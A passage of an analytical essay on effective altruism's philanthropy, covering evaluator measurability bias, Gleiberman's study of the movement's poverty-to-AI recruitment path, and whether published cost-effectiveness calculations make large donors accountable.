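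She gives more specific evidence about what evaluators reward. In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators gave its two highest ratings to nine organisations, eight of which worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and two sought to replace it. The evaluator said it had more confidence in estimates of short-term improvements than of long-term change to the system. Crary and other critics call this measurability bias. The ratings are consistent with such a bias, but they could also reflect a correct judgement that welfare reforms achieve more. They do not show how many organisations changed their plans to win a rating, which would be the closest parallel to the law school findings.

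Good evidence on that claim will be hard to collect if grantees are afraid to speak. *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, written by the head of the food fortification charity Fortify Health, welcomes the commitment as a possible turning point for organisations like his own. The charity has received money on GiveWell's recommendation, and the article tells readers to discount its optimism for that reason. Charity directors understand the effects on their organisations as well as almost anyone, but they also have unusually strong reasons to be polite about them.

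The same funders tripled their technical AI safety grants in a year without measuring how much risk the grants removed, so measurability bias poorly describes how they treat this field. If they recognized only benefits they could count, we would expect AI safety to have received almost nothing. Crary's deeper objection is to the idea that someone can work out how to do the most good from a neutral standpoint. That objection would apply to AI grants too, whether or not anyone attaches numbers to them.

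Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, followed effective altruism's online discussions for four years and analysed 4,836 documents, including forum posts, tax forms and recordings of meetings. She argues that the movement has always addressed two audiences. The public and new recruits heard about global poverty and carefully measured charities, while committed members were more concerned with AI and the far future. Measured results in health gave the movement credibility, and some recruits then moved on to AI and the far future. She quotes William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, writing in 2012 that newcomers often start with poverty or animals and come to accept the arguments about existential risk.

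If Gleiberman is right, AI safety gains authority from the figures for nets even when nobody computes a ratio. A donor who trusts an organisation because of its malaria figures may extend that trust to its AI grants, for which no comparable figures exist. Her documents are good evidence that leaders knew about this path and discussed how to present the movement, but weaker evidence of how many people took it or whether anyone was misled, because she observed public posts and did not interview members. Gleiberman also says the interest in AI was "hidden in plain sight", and Open Philanthropy announced it as a priority in 2016.

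Her claim that the movement is not primarily concerned with global poverty also fits its largest funder less well than it did. That funder has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, which it would have little reason to do if it used malaria only as an introduction to AI. However, the commitment came after her paper, and it is better evidence of the priorities of two donors and their advisers than of those of the members she studied.

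Defenders of quantified giving can reply that rich donors would have the same power without the numbers, and that outsiders would find it harder to challenge them. A foundation that funds whatever appeals to its founder also determines which charities succeed or fail, but outsiders have no calculation to check. GiveWell publishes its inputs, so a critic can argue that 56% is too high for malaria's share of child deaths and recalculate the result. Coefficient Giving's conversion exercise shows that such criticism can change where money goes, since doubts raised by GiveWell's researchers helped change its budget.

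This reply is persuasive that publishing a calculation obliges a donor to give reasons, but much less persuasive that it gives other people control, since the donor does not have to listen to them. Those researchers worked for an organisation whose opinion Coefficient Giving had asked for. A parent in Ituri who disagreed with the moral weights could not vote anyone out, and neither could a citizen who thought AI safety grants were making the technology more dangerous.

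Outsiders also need to see how much money goes to each cause, since that is the most important decision. In the discussion of the $1 billion, Dalva asked whether Coefficient Giving published an overview of its annual giving. Another member answered that it had done so as Open Philanthropy but now featured only selected grants, and recommended a volunteer-built database. Dalva then asked whether it gave any public details of how it divided money among worldviews, and nobody in the thread could point to any.
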